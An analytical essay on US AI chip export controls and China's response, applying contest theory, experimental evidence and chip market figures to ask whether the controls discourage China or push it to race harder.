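# Telling discouragement from escalation in China's response to AI chip export controls

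## The chip controls and the question they raise

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced chips used in artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, has revised these AI chip export controls several times, mostly to tighten them but sometimes to loosen them. The controls limit what China can buy, but it is unclear whether they also change how hard China tries to build the strongest AI. Its firms and government may put in less effort because they have fallen behind, or they may put in more.

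### What the controls cover

AI developers need computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run it. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts its numerical settings. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world at the time, keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Running the finished model, known as inference, uses compute for every answer, so a developer short of chips has to restrict use, slow the service or offer a smaller model. A good AI chip needs fast arithmetic, memory that can supply data quickly enough to keep up, and fast links to neighbouring chips. US rules have limited each of these at one time or another.

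The chip controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send China chips above a performance threshold, or computers containing them. Most applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal was the default. The rule also applied to many chips made outside the United States by companies that rely on American technology. It covered chipmaking tools and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a US list of organisations that can receive controlled goods only under licence.

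Chipmaking tools matter because a country that cannot buy chips can try to make them. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to more of these tools and to high-bandwidth memory. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses, and to impair the growth of its domestic chip industry. Both concern China's ability to do these things rather than its willingness to keep trying.

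For four years, Chinese firms could still rent AI chips that US export controls barred them from buying. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Data centres in South-East Asia could therefore legally buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Chinese developers, an arrangement that the consultant Paul Triolo described to Pak in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented capacity abroad supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent. The smuggling figure can only be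 rough, because smugglers do not disclose their sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips can run a modest service but are far too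 few to train a frontier model.

Linked sites are counted together, so a data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting work among them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next.

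### The rules and their reversals

A US rule's announcement, its publication in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and its entry into force can fall on different dates, and accounts of the controls often mix them up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the second round of rules on 17 October 2023 (*Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access*). Its chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect a month later.

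Two sources give different dates for the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives 15 January 2025, while Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* gives 13 January. The BIS press release on remote access, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November 2026. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

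The government imposed the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip by notifying the company directly, without publishing a rule, so the months in the table come from Nvidia's announcements. President Trump announced the permission for the H200 in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned it into law five weeks later.

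| Date | US action | What China could or could not get |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 (in stages to 21 October) | First controls | Lost without a licence: Nvidia's A100 and H100, advanced chipmaking tools. Still on sale: versions with slower links |
| 17 October 2023 (in force 17 November) | New chip thresholds, more tools, more countries | Lost: the slower-linked A800 and H800. Still possible: weaker chips, for which Nvidia designed the H20 |
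| 2 December 2024 | Controls on tools and memory | Lost: 24 types of tool, 3 types of software, most high-bandwidth memory; 140 more organisations joined the Entity List |
| 15 January 2025; withdrawn 13 May 2025 | Diffusion rule | Little change for China, which older rules already covered. BIS never enforced the scheme |
| April 2025; reversed July 2025 | H20 ban | Lost in April; in July Washington promised licences |
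| December 2025; formal on 15 January 2026 | H200 permission | Available case by case, up to half the volume shipped to US customers |
| 16 November 2026 (in force 19 November) | Remote-access rule | Lost without a licence: rented compute above the limit. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American |

Nvidia's chip redesigns drove part of this back and forth. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS dropped link speed as a test in 2023 and adopted "performance density", which measures processing performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has much weaker arithmetic but fast memory, making it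 better suited to running models than to training them.

The H200 is a stronger chip, but permission to apply for it does not guarantee delivery. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

These changes make the controls hard to study as a single event with one starting date. A Chinese firm planning a data centre in 2025 could buy the H20 in March but not in April, and heard in July that it might be able to again. If the firm held back an order during those months, it may just have been waiting for the next rule. The November 2026 rule is probably not the last change either. Within days, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the US-China détente.

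### Four readings of China's behaviour

There are at least four ways to describe what a laggard, the competitor that is behind, does under such pressure. They differ over its effort, meaning the resources it chooses to put into the race rather than the results it gets.

Under constraint, the laggard still wants to do more but produces less because it cannot get the chips. For example, Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but may now have to wait until 2027 because of the remote-access rule, according to a Reuters report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily.

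Discouragement would look much the same from outside. The laggard could do more, but it reduces its effort because its chance of winning has fallen. Zhipu would be an example if it had all the chips it needed for GLM-5.5 but shelved the model because it judged that it could not catch up with American developers. Clear real examples are hard to find because firms seldom announce that they have given up, and a firm in China that has done so can blame the chip shortage.

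Escalation means that the laggard chooses to make more effort than it would have made without the controls. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, may be an example. It spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development while it builds a domestic supply chain for chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But Huawei already spent heavily on research before October 2022, and it had lost access to American technology in 2019 under earlier measures aimed at the company itself. Establishing escalation would require knowing how much of the $27 billion Huawei would have spent without the controls, which annual reports cannot show.

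In redirection, the laggard moves effort from one race to another. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese government used to put most of its chip support into manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain on sale, but it now commits very large sums to domestic chip research. That shift took place within the chip industry. For the AI race, a more telling case would be a developer that cut its training budget and spent the difference on designing its own chips. Its total spending would not change, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the shift.

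China's lag in AI comes up constantly in arguments about the controls, but it can't show which of these readings is right, because it is a lag in output and the readings differ about effort. China could be behind because it is discouraged and has eased off, because it is constrained by a lack of chips, or because it has redirected its money away from models. It could also be behind while escalating, since it started behind and extra effort takes years to show in results.

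The other observation is that China is spending more. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, and the controls raise the price, so spending can rise even if China buys less compute. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, made the point about cost to Pak when the remote-access rule came out. Suppose a firm used to buy ten units of compute at a price of 10 each, and middlemen and scarcity now push the price to 20. If the firm buys seven units, its compute falls by 30 per cent but its spending rises from 100 to 140, which would look like escalation to an observer who saw only the accounts.

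Spending more than before is also different from spending more than one would have without the controls. AI budgets have grown in many countries since 2022, whether or not those countries faced export controls. A firm's spending might have risen from 100 to 150 over the period, at steady prices. If it would have reached 120 without controls, the firm has escalated. If it would have reached 200, then either the firm's effort or its access is lower than it would have been, even though its spending rose. Telling these cases apart requires the figure for spending without controls, called the counterfactual, which nobody has observed.

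### What it takes to tell them apart

Economists call this an identification problem. Several causes can fit the same observation, and collecting more observations of the same kind does not help. Researchers can tell the causes apart only with evidence that would differ depending on which cause is at work.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. For two explanations A and B, the odds of A against B after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio

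P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true).

Suppose that A is escalation, that B is an industrial policy which Beijing settled long before the controls, and that each makes a large new chip subsidy 90 per cent likely. The ratio is 1, and the announcement of such a subsidy, however enormous, should leave the odds where they were. An observation with a probability of 80 per cent under A and 20 per cent under B would multiply the odds by four. (The percentages are invented; real ones are a matter of judgement, and a good deal of the disagreement about China comes down to them.)

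Loosening the rules gives better evidence than tightening them, because constrained and discouraged firms should then behave differently. When Washington permits a chip that it used to refuse, a firm that lacked only chips should order as many as the licences allow, while a firm that has lowered its aims should order none, or just enough to serve its existing customers. The H200 permission of January 2026 looks like such a test, but an imperfect one. Beijing has set its own limits on the purchase of American chips, so a missing order may reflect a government instruction more than a company's ambition. Eager buying would count against discouragement, but it would fit escalation as well as constraint.

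The difference matters because one argument for a large American lead depends on China being discouraged. It holds that a leader with a wide margin can slow down and test its systems properly, while a laggard with no hope of catching up stops pushing, so the race becomes less intense. If China is only constrained, the United States still gains useful time, but only while the controls are enforced, and China is ready to speed up whenever it gets chips through smuggling, a change of policy in Washington or its own factories. If China has escalated, the American lead has intensified the race. If it has redirected its efforts, competition over models may ease somewhat while it works to make its own chips, but success there would remove the means by which the United States holds its lead. An American government that mistook a shortage of chips for a loss of will might ease off in the belief that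 China had done the same.

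## What contest theory predicts for the side that is behind

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies contests in which rivals cannot recover their effort, whether they win or lose. Economists have applied it to lobbying, sport, election campaigns and patent races, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on patent-race models from the 1970s and 1980s to study AI developers. The theory's best-known claim about unequal rivals is the discouragement effect, in which a weak contestant gains little from trying harder, so it tries less, and the strong contestant can then ease off too.

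Two standard models predict the size of the effect. In both, two sides compete for one prize worth V. The leader chooses effort x1 and the laggard chooses effort x2, which might be measured in units of compute used to train AI models. Each unit costs the leader c1 and the laggard c2. The chip controls raise c2, because a Chinese developer now has to pay middlemen, rent chips abroad or make do with weaker ones.

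### When luck plays a part

In the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, effort works like buying raffle tickets. The laggard wins with probability x2/(x1 + x2), so its expected profit is

V·x2/(x1 + x2) − c2·x2.

It keeps adding effort until one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly what the unit costs. For the laggard this means V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2, and for the leader V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so a side that pays twice as much per unit buys half as many units as its rival. Substituting this back gives the laggard's effort:

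x2 = V·c1/(c1 + c2)².

Its spending is c2 times that amount.

Suppose V is 100 and c1 is 1. If c2 is also 1, each side buys 25 units of effort. If the controls double c2 to 2, the laggard's effort falls to 11.1 units and its chance of winning drops from a half to a third, but its spending falls only from 25 to 22.2. The leader's effort also falls, from 25 units to 22.2.

Spending can even rise while effort falls. Suppose China's effort had initially cost 0.5 a unit, less than its rival's, and the controls raised that cost to 1. Its effort would fall from 44.4 to 25, but its spending would rise from 22.2 to 25. Spending is therefore a poor measure of effort, and growth in Chinese capital expenditure is not by itself evidence against discouragement.

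### When the bigger effort always wins

The all-pay auction removes luck, so the side that makes the larger effort always wins the prize, and neither side recovers its effort. Neither can settle on a fixed effort, because a rival who guessed it could win with one unit more. Each side therefore picks its effort at random from a range. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) gives the solution for rivals who value the prize differently. The same solution applies to rivals with different costs if V/c replaces each side's valuation.

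When c2 is 2, the laggard never buys more than 50 units, because 50 units cost it the whole prize. The leader can therefore guarantee a win with slightly over 50 units, for a profit of about 50. It will choose a smaller effort only if that also earns 50 on average. An effort close to zero costs almost nothing and wins only when the laggard stays out, so in equilibrium the laggard must stay out half the time. In general, it stays out with probability 1 − c1/c2.

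When the laggard enters, its effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, so it averages 25. Counting the times it stays out, the average is 12.5. In general, the laggard's average effort is V·c1/(2·c2²) and its average spending is V·c1/(2·c2). At equal costs both averages are 50, so doubling c2 cuts the laggard's effort by three quarters and its spending by half.

| Laggard's unit cost (leader's = 1) | Lottery: effort | Lottery: spending | All-pay: effort | All-pay: spending |
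|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3.1 | 12.5 |

At a cost of 0.5, the "laggard" is the stronger side. If its cost rises to 1 in the all-pay auction, its effort does not change, so its spending doubles.

AI development is probably closer to the lottery than to the all-pay auction. A developer with somewhat less compute may have a better idea, and customers do not all switch to whichever model ranks highest that month. If they did, or if one breakthrough decided the race, the all-pay auction would fit better and the side that is behind would have much more reason to give up.

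### Dearer chips or a stronger rival

A rise in c2 makes each unit of the laggard's effort more expensive, and it also puts the laggard behind. *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions* (Yoon, 2017) separates these absolute and relative effects, and we can do the same with the lottery numbers above. If both sides' costs doubled, each would still have an even chance of winning but would buy 12.5 units of effort instead of 25. This is the absolute effect, an ordinary response to a higher price. If the leader's cost then returned to 1, the relative effect would lower the laggard's effort from 12.5 to 11.1.

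Only that last fall, of one ninth, is strictly discouragement, because it is the only one caused by the laggard's worsened chances. In the all-pay auction, the higher price halves the laggard's effort, and falling behind halves it again. So even if Chinese compute had dropped by more than half after the controls, most of the drop could be a response to the higher price by firms that wanted to win as much as before.

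Effort in both models is also proportional to the prize, V, so at a cost of 2, a prize of 225 would bring the laggard's lottery effort back to 25. A control that also persuaded Beijing that AI was worth two and a half times what it had thought would make China try harder, despite the higher cost. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. The laggard becomes "desperate" when it is confident that the technology is possible and puts a low enough cost on catastrophe.

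### A second race, for cheaper chips

The analysis so far has treated the laggard's cost as fixed, but China can also try to lower its cost by making its own chips. In the lottery, the laggard's expected profit is V·(c1/(c1 + c2))², which is 25 at a cost of 1, 20.7 at a cost of 1.2 and 11.1 at a cost of 2. Lowering its cost to 1 therefore raises expected profit by 13.9 for a laggard that starts at 2, but by only 4.3 for one that starts at 1.2.

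Suppose that a chip programme costs 8 and is sure to succeed. The laggard does not start it under mild controls, with c2 at 1.2, but does under strict ones, with c2 at 2. Moving from mild to strict controls thus cuts its effort in models from 20.7 to 11.1 but raises its total spending, including the chip programme, from 24.8 to 30.2. This would look like discouragement to someone counting new models and like escalation to someone counting money, though the laggard has redirected its effort. Once the programme succeeds, its effort in models rises to 25, higher than under mild controls.

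These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Nobody has measured V or c2 for China, and it is generous to assume that the programme is certain to succeed. With an even chance of success, it would be worth only 6.9, and the laggard would not pay 8 for it. US controls on chipmaking tools lower this chance. The leader has good reason to want them, since it would lose 19.4 if the laggard's cost fell from 2 to 1, which is more than the laggard would gain.

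The result also depends on luck affecting who wins the race. In the all-pay auction, the laggard's expected profit is zero until its cost drops below the leader's, so it would gain nothing by merely catching up. Still, a separate game-theoretic model of export controls gives a result similar to the lottery's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that in this model, very strict controls can speed up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let circumvention continue.

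### How far the theory supports discouragement

*Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) concludes that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in one-off contests, although economists often treat it as settled. The effect in question is that inequality between the two sides lowers their total effort. In one of the paper's examples, an advantage makes a contestant's own effort count for more and its rival's for less. With a 10 per cent advantage, the stronger side raises its effort from 1 to 1.10 and the weaker side cuts its own from 1 to 0.91, so total effort rises slightly.

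The weaker side does try less in that example, but the leader does not relax. The argument that a large American lead makes for a calmer race requires both. In the lottery, total effort is V/(c1 + c2). If controls raised China's cost from 1 to 1.5 while cheaper chips at home cut America's from 1 to 0.5, total effort would stay at 50, with China contributing 12.5 and America 37.5.

Moving in turn has a similar effect when the rivals' costs are unequal. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) recalls a 1993 result by the economist Bruce Linster that the order of moves makes no difference in a two-player lottery contest, but this holds only for equal rivals. If the leader can commit first and the laggard's cost is 2 per unit, the leader buys 50 units. The laggard then buys nothing, because a first unit would give it about a 1-in-50 chance of a prize of 100, which is worth no more than the 2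 it costs. The laggard is completely discouraged, yet total effort is 50, as high as between equals, because the leader has doubled its effort to keep the laggard out.

Both models also assume that each side knows how much the other wants to win. Kirkegaard drops this assumption for the all-pay auction and finds that when one of two equal rivals becomes slightly stronger, both spend more. A weaker side that values the prize highly has to bid more to stay in contention, while one that values it little bids less. The weaker side's effort falls towards zero only when the gap is large.

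Suppose the prize is worth anything from 0 to 100 to each side, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. Under Yoon's formulas, when the laggard's cost per unit of effort doubles from 1 to 2, its average effort falls from 16.7 to 8.3 but its spending stays at 16.7. The fall in effort therefore comes entirely from the higher cost, not from being behind. This kind of uncertainty is realistic for AI because developers keep their best systems private for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this delay by letting rivals see a new capability only some time after a developer has reached it.

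A contest may also reward contestants who don't win. With two contestants, a consolation prize makes both try less because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. But Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, show that when one of three contestants is very strong, a second prize can draw the most effort from all three, because the two weaker ones have a prize within reach. More generally, Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find that making prizes more unequal can raise or lower effort, depending on how likely contestants are to be efficient.

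The prize can also be prestige. In Reichert's *Contests for Perception* (2025), contestants want an onlooker to believe that they are able. A wider gap in ability makes a win more informative to the onlooker, so up to a point it can raise effort. A government that wants the world to see it as a technological power may have a similar motive, which estimates of the AI market's value would not capture.

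All of these are single contests, whereas AI developers compete over one generation of models after another. Repetition can produce discouragement even between rivals who start equal. Drugov and Ryvkin explain that in a series where the first to a set number of wins takes the prize, the leader values the next win more, because it brings the leader closer to the prize but at best brings the follower level. In one such model, by Konrad and Kovenock, a contestant gives up completely as soon as it falls behind. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) adds that in contests of this type even an accidental early loss can hold a contestant back indefinitely.

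Yet small changes to the assumptions undo this result as well. Drugov and Ryvkin cite work by Alan Gelder in which losing the whole series carries an added penalty and contestants care less about the distant future than about the present. The trailing side can then make a last stand, putting in more effort when it is close to defeat. A state that regards losing the AI race as a threat to its security is closer to Gelder's contestant than to one that faces no penalty for losing. Theory alone therefore cannot establish that China is discouraged.

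### What people do in experiments

Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) had 192 subjects, most of them students in Munich, play a lottery contest in pairs over 30 rounds. The subjects bought lottery tickets with points worth a cent each, competing for 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last 10. In half of the sessions everyone got one ticket per point, and in the other half one member of each pair got two. The weaker subject still got one ticket per point and only the rival was stronger, so the design separates discouragement from the effect of a higher price.

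Contest theory predicts that both members of an unequal pair will invest one ninth less than equals do. For the small prize, the weaker subjects invested 54.0 points on average in the later rounds, about a tenth less than the 60.3 among equals. For the large prize they invested 191.2, more than a quarter less than the 260.3 among equals. The stronger subjects invested almost as much as equals did, with 58.7 for the small prize and 259.0 for the large one. March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win, and keep investing because losing would disappoint them more.

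Inexperience may explain part of the large drop. The weaker subjects invested 155.0 in the first three rounds with the large prize and 230.3 in the last three. Evenly matched subjects invested 256.2 in those last rounds, a gap of 10 per cent, which is close to what theory predicts.

Other studies that March and Sahm review report mixed results for favourites. In one, favourites with a two-to-one advantage kept up their effort, but both sides invested less when the advantage was four to one. In another, by Miguel Fonseca, both sides invested less when the advantage was seven to three, though the prize was only 20 pence.

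Outside the laboratory, *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) finds the usual discouragement among lower-ability contestants. Drugov and Ryvkin list sports studies that found competitors performed worse against a star in golf and chess, but better in sprinting and swimming.

The evidence that the weaker side becomes discouraged is thus stronger than the evidence that the leader relaxes. But we can learn little from students playing for a few euros about how large either effect would be between two governments, and none of these contestants could start a second race to lower their costs.

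### Two states with many firms each

The models have two contestants, but the AI race has two states and many companies. More contestants make discouragement much stronger if they all compete for the same prize. In a two-player lottery contest, the laggard always makes some effort. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that with three players, one stays out altogether if the ratio of its cost to the value it puts on the prize exceeds the sum of the other two players' ratios.

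A Chinese firm facing two American firms that each have a cost of 1 per unit would therefore drop out at a cost of 2. Against five such firms, it would drop out at 1.25. The five would buy 80 units in total, so the Chinese firm's first unit would have about a 1-in-80 chance of winning a prize of 100, which is worth 1.25.

If there were only one worldwide prize, even modest controls should have driven most Chinese developers out of frontier AI. They have not done so. Zhipu, for example, was preparing its next model when the remote-access rule came out. One explanation is that Chinese developers also compete with each other for customers at home, where the controls raise everyone's costs together. Suppose that ten equal firms compete for a home market worth 100 to the winner. In the lottery, each spends 9, whatever chips cost. If the controls double the cost of chips, each firm gets half as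 much compute, but no firm's chance of winning changes. Chinese compute would fall by half without any discouragement.

The assumption of a single decision-maker suits the two governments better than their firms. Cheaper Chinese chips would benefit every Chinese developer, so no single developer has enough reason to pay to develop them, and the second race depends on the state or on a chipmaker such as Huawei. The state can also keep its developers in the first race by subsidising them. If China's cost is 2 per unit of effort and the government pays half, firms behave as though the cost were 1 and buy 25 units again. The country then spends 50 on effort that used to cost 25.

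The government of a leading country might ease off if its rival fell behind, but American companies may not be able to, because they also compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Discouragement in China would do little to slow an American company whose closest competitor was also American.

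The models' least realistic assumption is that the laggard can buy as many chips as it likes at the price c2. In practice, it may not be able to get a licence. Suppose that the laggard pays only 1 a unit in the lottery but can get no more than 8 units. It buys all 8, and the leader responds with 20.3. Another unit would then be worth about 2.5 times the official price to the laggard. This laggard makes less effort than one that pays 2 a unit and chooses to buy 11.1, but it would pay a smuggler's mark-up for more, whereas the other has all the compute it wants at the price it faces.

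## The view that controls make China race harder

Many critics of the AI chip export controls believe the controls have made China try harder, above all at making its own chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a "more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push toward semiconductor autonomy" and attributes much of it to the controls. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls helped convince Chinese policymakers and firms "that technological self-sufficiency was no longer optional". Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

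The best-known advocate of this view is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In 2025 he told investors that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American rivals strengthens them abroad and leaves the United States worse off, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He made the same case to Congress in December 2026, while accepting some limits on sales for national security. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, whose AI market he values at $50 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) quotes the Republican senator John Kennedy as saying, "I don’t consider him to be an objective, credible source". But the CSIS researchers, who don't sell chips, reach much the same conclusion as Huang.

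Their claim is about chips, and none of them argues that the controls have sped up China's frontier models. CSIS accepts that the controls slowed the deployment of large models in the short run, and Castro accepts that they delayed projects and forced companies to use worse technology. If the claim is right, China has escalated its effort to make chips, perhaps partly by redirecting effort from building models.

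### How a ban creates a guaranteed market

The Chinese government pressed firms to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results. A firm that bought a worse chip out of patriotism ended up with slower products, while its competitors shared any benefit to the domestic industry. Chipmakers had money but too few demanding customers. According to CSIS, China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014 and aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own demand by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 30 per cent.

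The controls changed this by taking away the better product. A company that cannot get enough Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei or another Chinese maker. Those sales pay for research and new production, and the customers find faults the maker would have missed and write software for the chips. Castro points out that Chinese developers used to build on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but many now design their products for domestic hardware. This makes it easier to keep buying Chinese chips and harder to return to Nvidia.

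Investors have bet on this market. The chip designer Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose 500 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese suppliers taking 86 per cent, according to *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

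Beijing has also guaranteed customers for Chinese suppliers. It reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Companies building new chip plants must now show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, with a long-term goal of 100%, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. This equipment rule gives Chinese toolmakers the kind of captive customers that the chip controls gave Huawei. It is also a fairly good sign of effort, because Beijing is imposing it even though plants that have to use inferior tools will probably make fewer good chips in their first years.

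Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened. By CSIS's figures, their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. CSIS thinks most of this growth came from tools for older kinds of chip, so it is weaker evidence about AI chips than the totals suggest. The Decoder credits the equipment rule with a 30 per cent rise in revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, but that rise came in the first half of 2025, before the rule was publicly reported.

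The best figures on AI chips themselves come from the market research firm IDC. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks grew.

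Chinese chip output grew. Huawei's rising market share does not show this by itself, because its share would rise whenever Nvidia sold less, even if Huawei made no more chips. But IDC's percentages imply that total shipments rose from about 1.9 million to 2.0 million, so Chinese makers roughly replaced the half a million chips that Nvidia no longer supplied. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia’s China AI GPU market share has plummeted* (2025). IDC still gave Nvidia 34 per cent in 2026, though it did not say whether it had counted smuggled chips.

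A guaranteed market also cannot raise chip output when the factories are full. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho says SMIC, China's top chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. In the short run, another captive customer only makes the queue longer. The extra money can pay for new factories, but US controls on chipmaking tools limit what those factories can do.

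### Why permitted chips may be unsafe to rely on

Castro also argues that Chinese firms can't trust American technology to remain available. "Companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses around technologies that may disappear" when the rules or the president change, he writes, so Chinese firms invest in alternatives they can control. If he is right, an export control such as the short-lived H20 ban of 2025 keeps pushing firms toward those alternatives after Washington lifts it.

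Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar argument after Nvidia stopped shipping its H200 chips to China in November 2026. It quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that a long halt could speed up China's move to domestic chips. The newspaper has reasons to present American controls as self-defeating, but it also quoted another analyst who expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time.

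However, uncertainty affects firms and governments differently. A ban stops future deliveries but doesn't take away the chips a firm already has, so a firm that expects a permitted chip to become unavailable has a reason to buy as many as it can right away. The Decoder reports that Beijing wanted to stop companies from stockpiling H200s, which suggests that they were doing so or were about to. The government has to think about which suppliers the country will have in ten years, and a stockpile of American chips doesn't help much with that.

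### The chips that Beijing turned away

The strongest evidence for this view is that Beijing has refused chips that Washington was willing to sell. It did not refuse them at first. Nvidia sold just over $17 billion of chips in China in its 2025 financial year, most of them H20s, according to Antena 3. The controls had been in force for more than two years by then.

Beijing's attitude changed in the summer of 2025. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) recounts that in July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, claimed that Nvidia's H20 chip might contain back doors that would let outsiders track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. In September, the regulator barred companies including Alibaba and ByteDance from testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Chinese firms had been about to order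 tens of thousands of them. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reported that over three months in late 2025 officials discouraged leading technology companies from using the H20, and in some cases banned it.

President Trump then offered the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about large orders almost at once, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025), a Reuters report in Business Day. They wanted the H200 because no Chinese chip could match it for training models. Chinese officials called in both companies and Tencent to ask how many they needed. The officials also considered tying each company's imports to how many Chinese chips it bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One proposal would have required every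 H200 purchase to include a fixed ratio of domestic chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

In January 2026, the Chinese government first told companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips and then blocked imports except in special cases such as university research. A source told Reuters that officials' wording was so severe "that it is basically a ban for now". By then, according to BGR, Chinese firms had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Those orders equal the total number of AI chips, from all makers, that IDC counted in China in the first half of the year.

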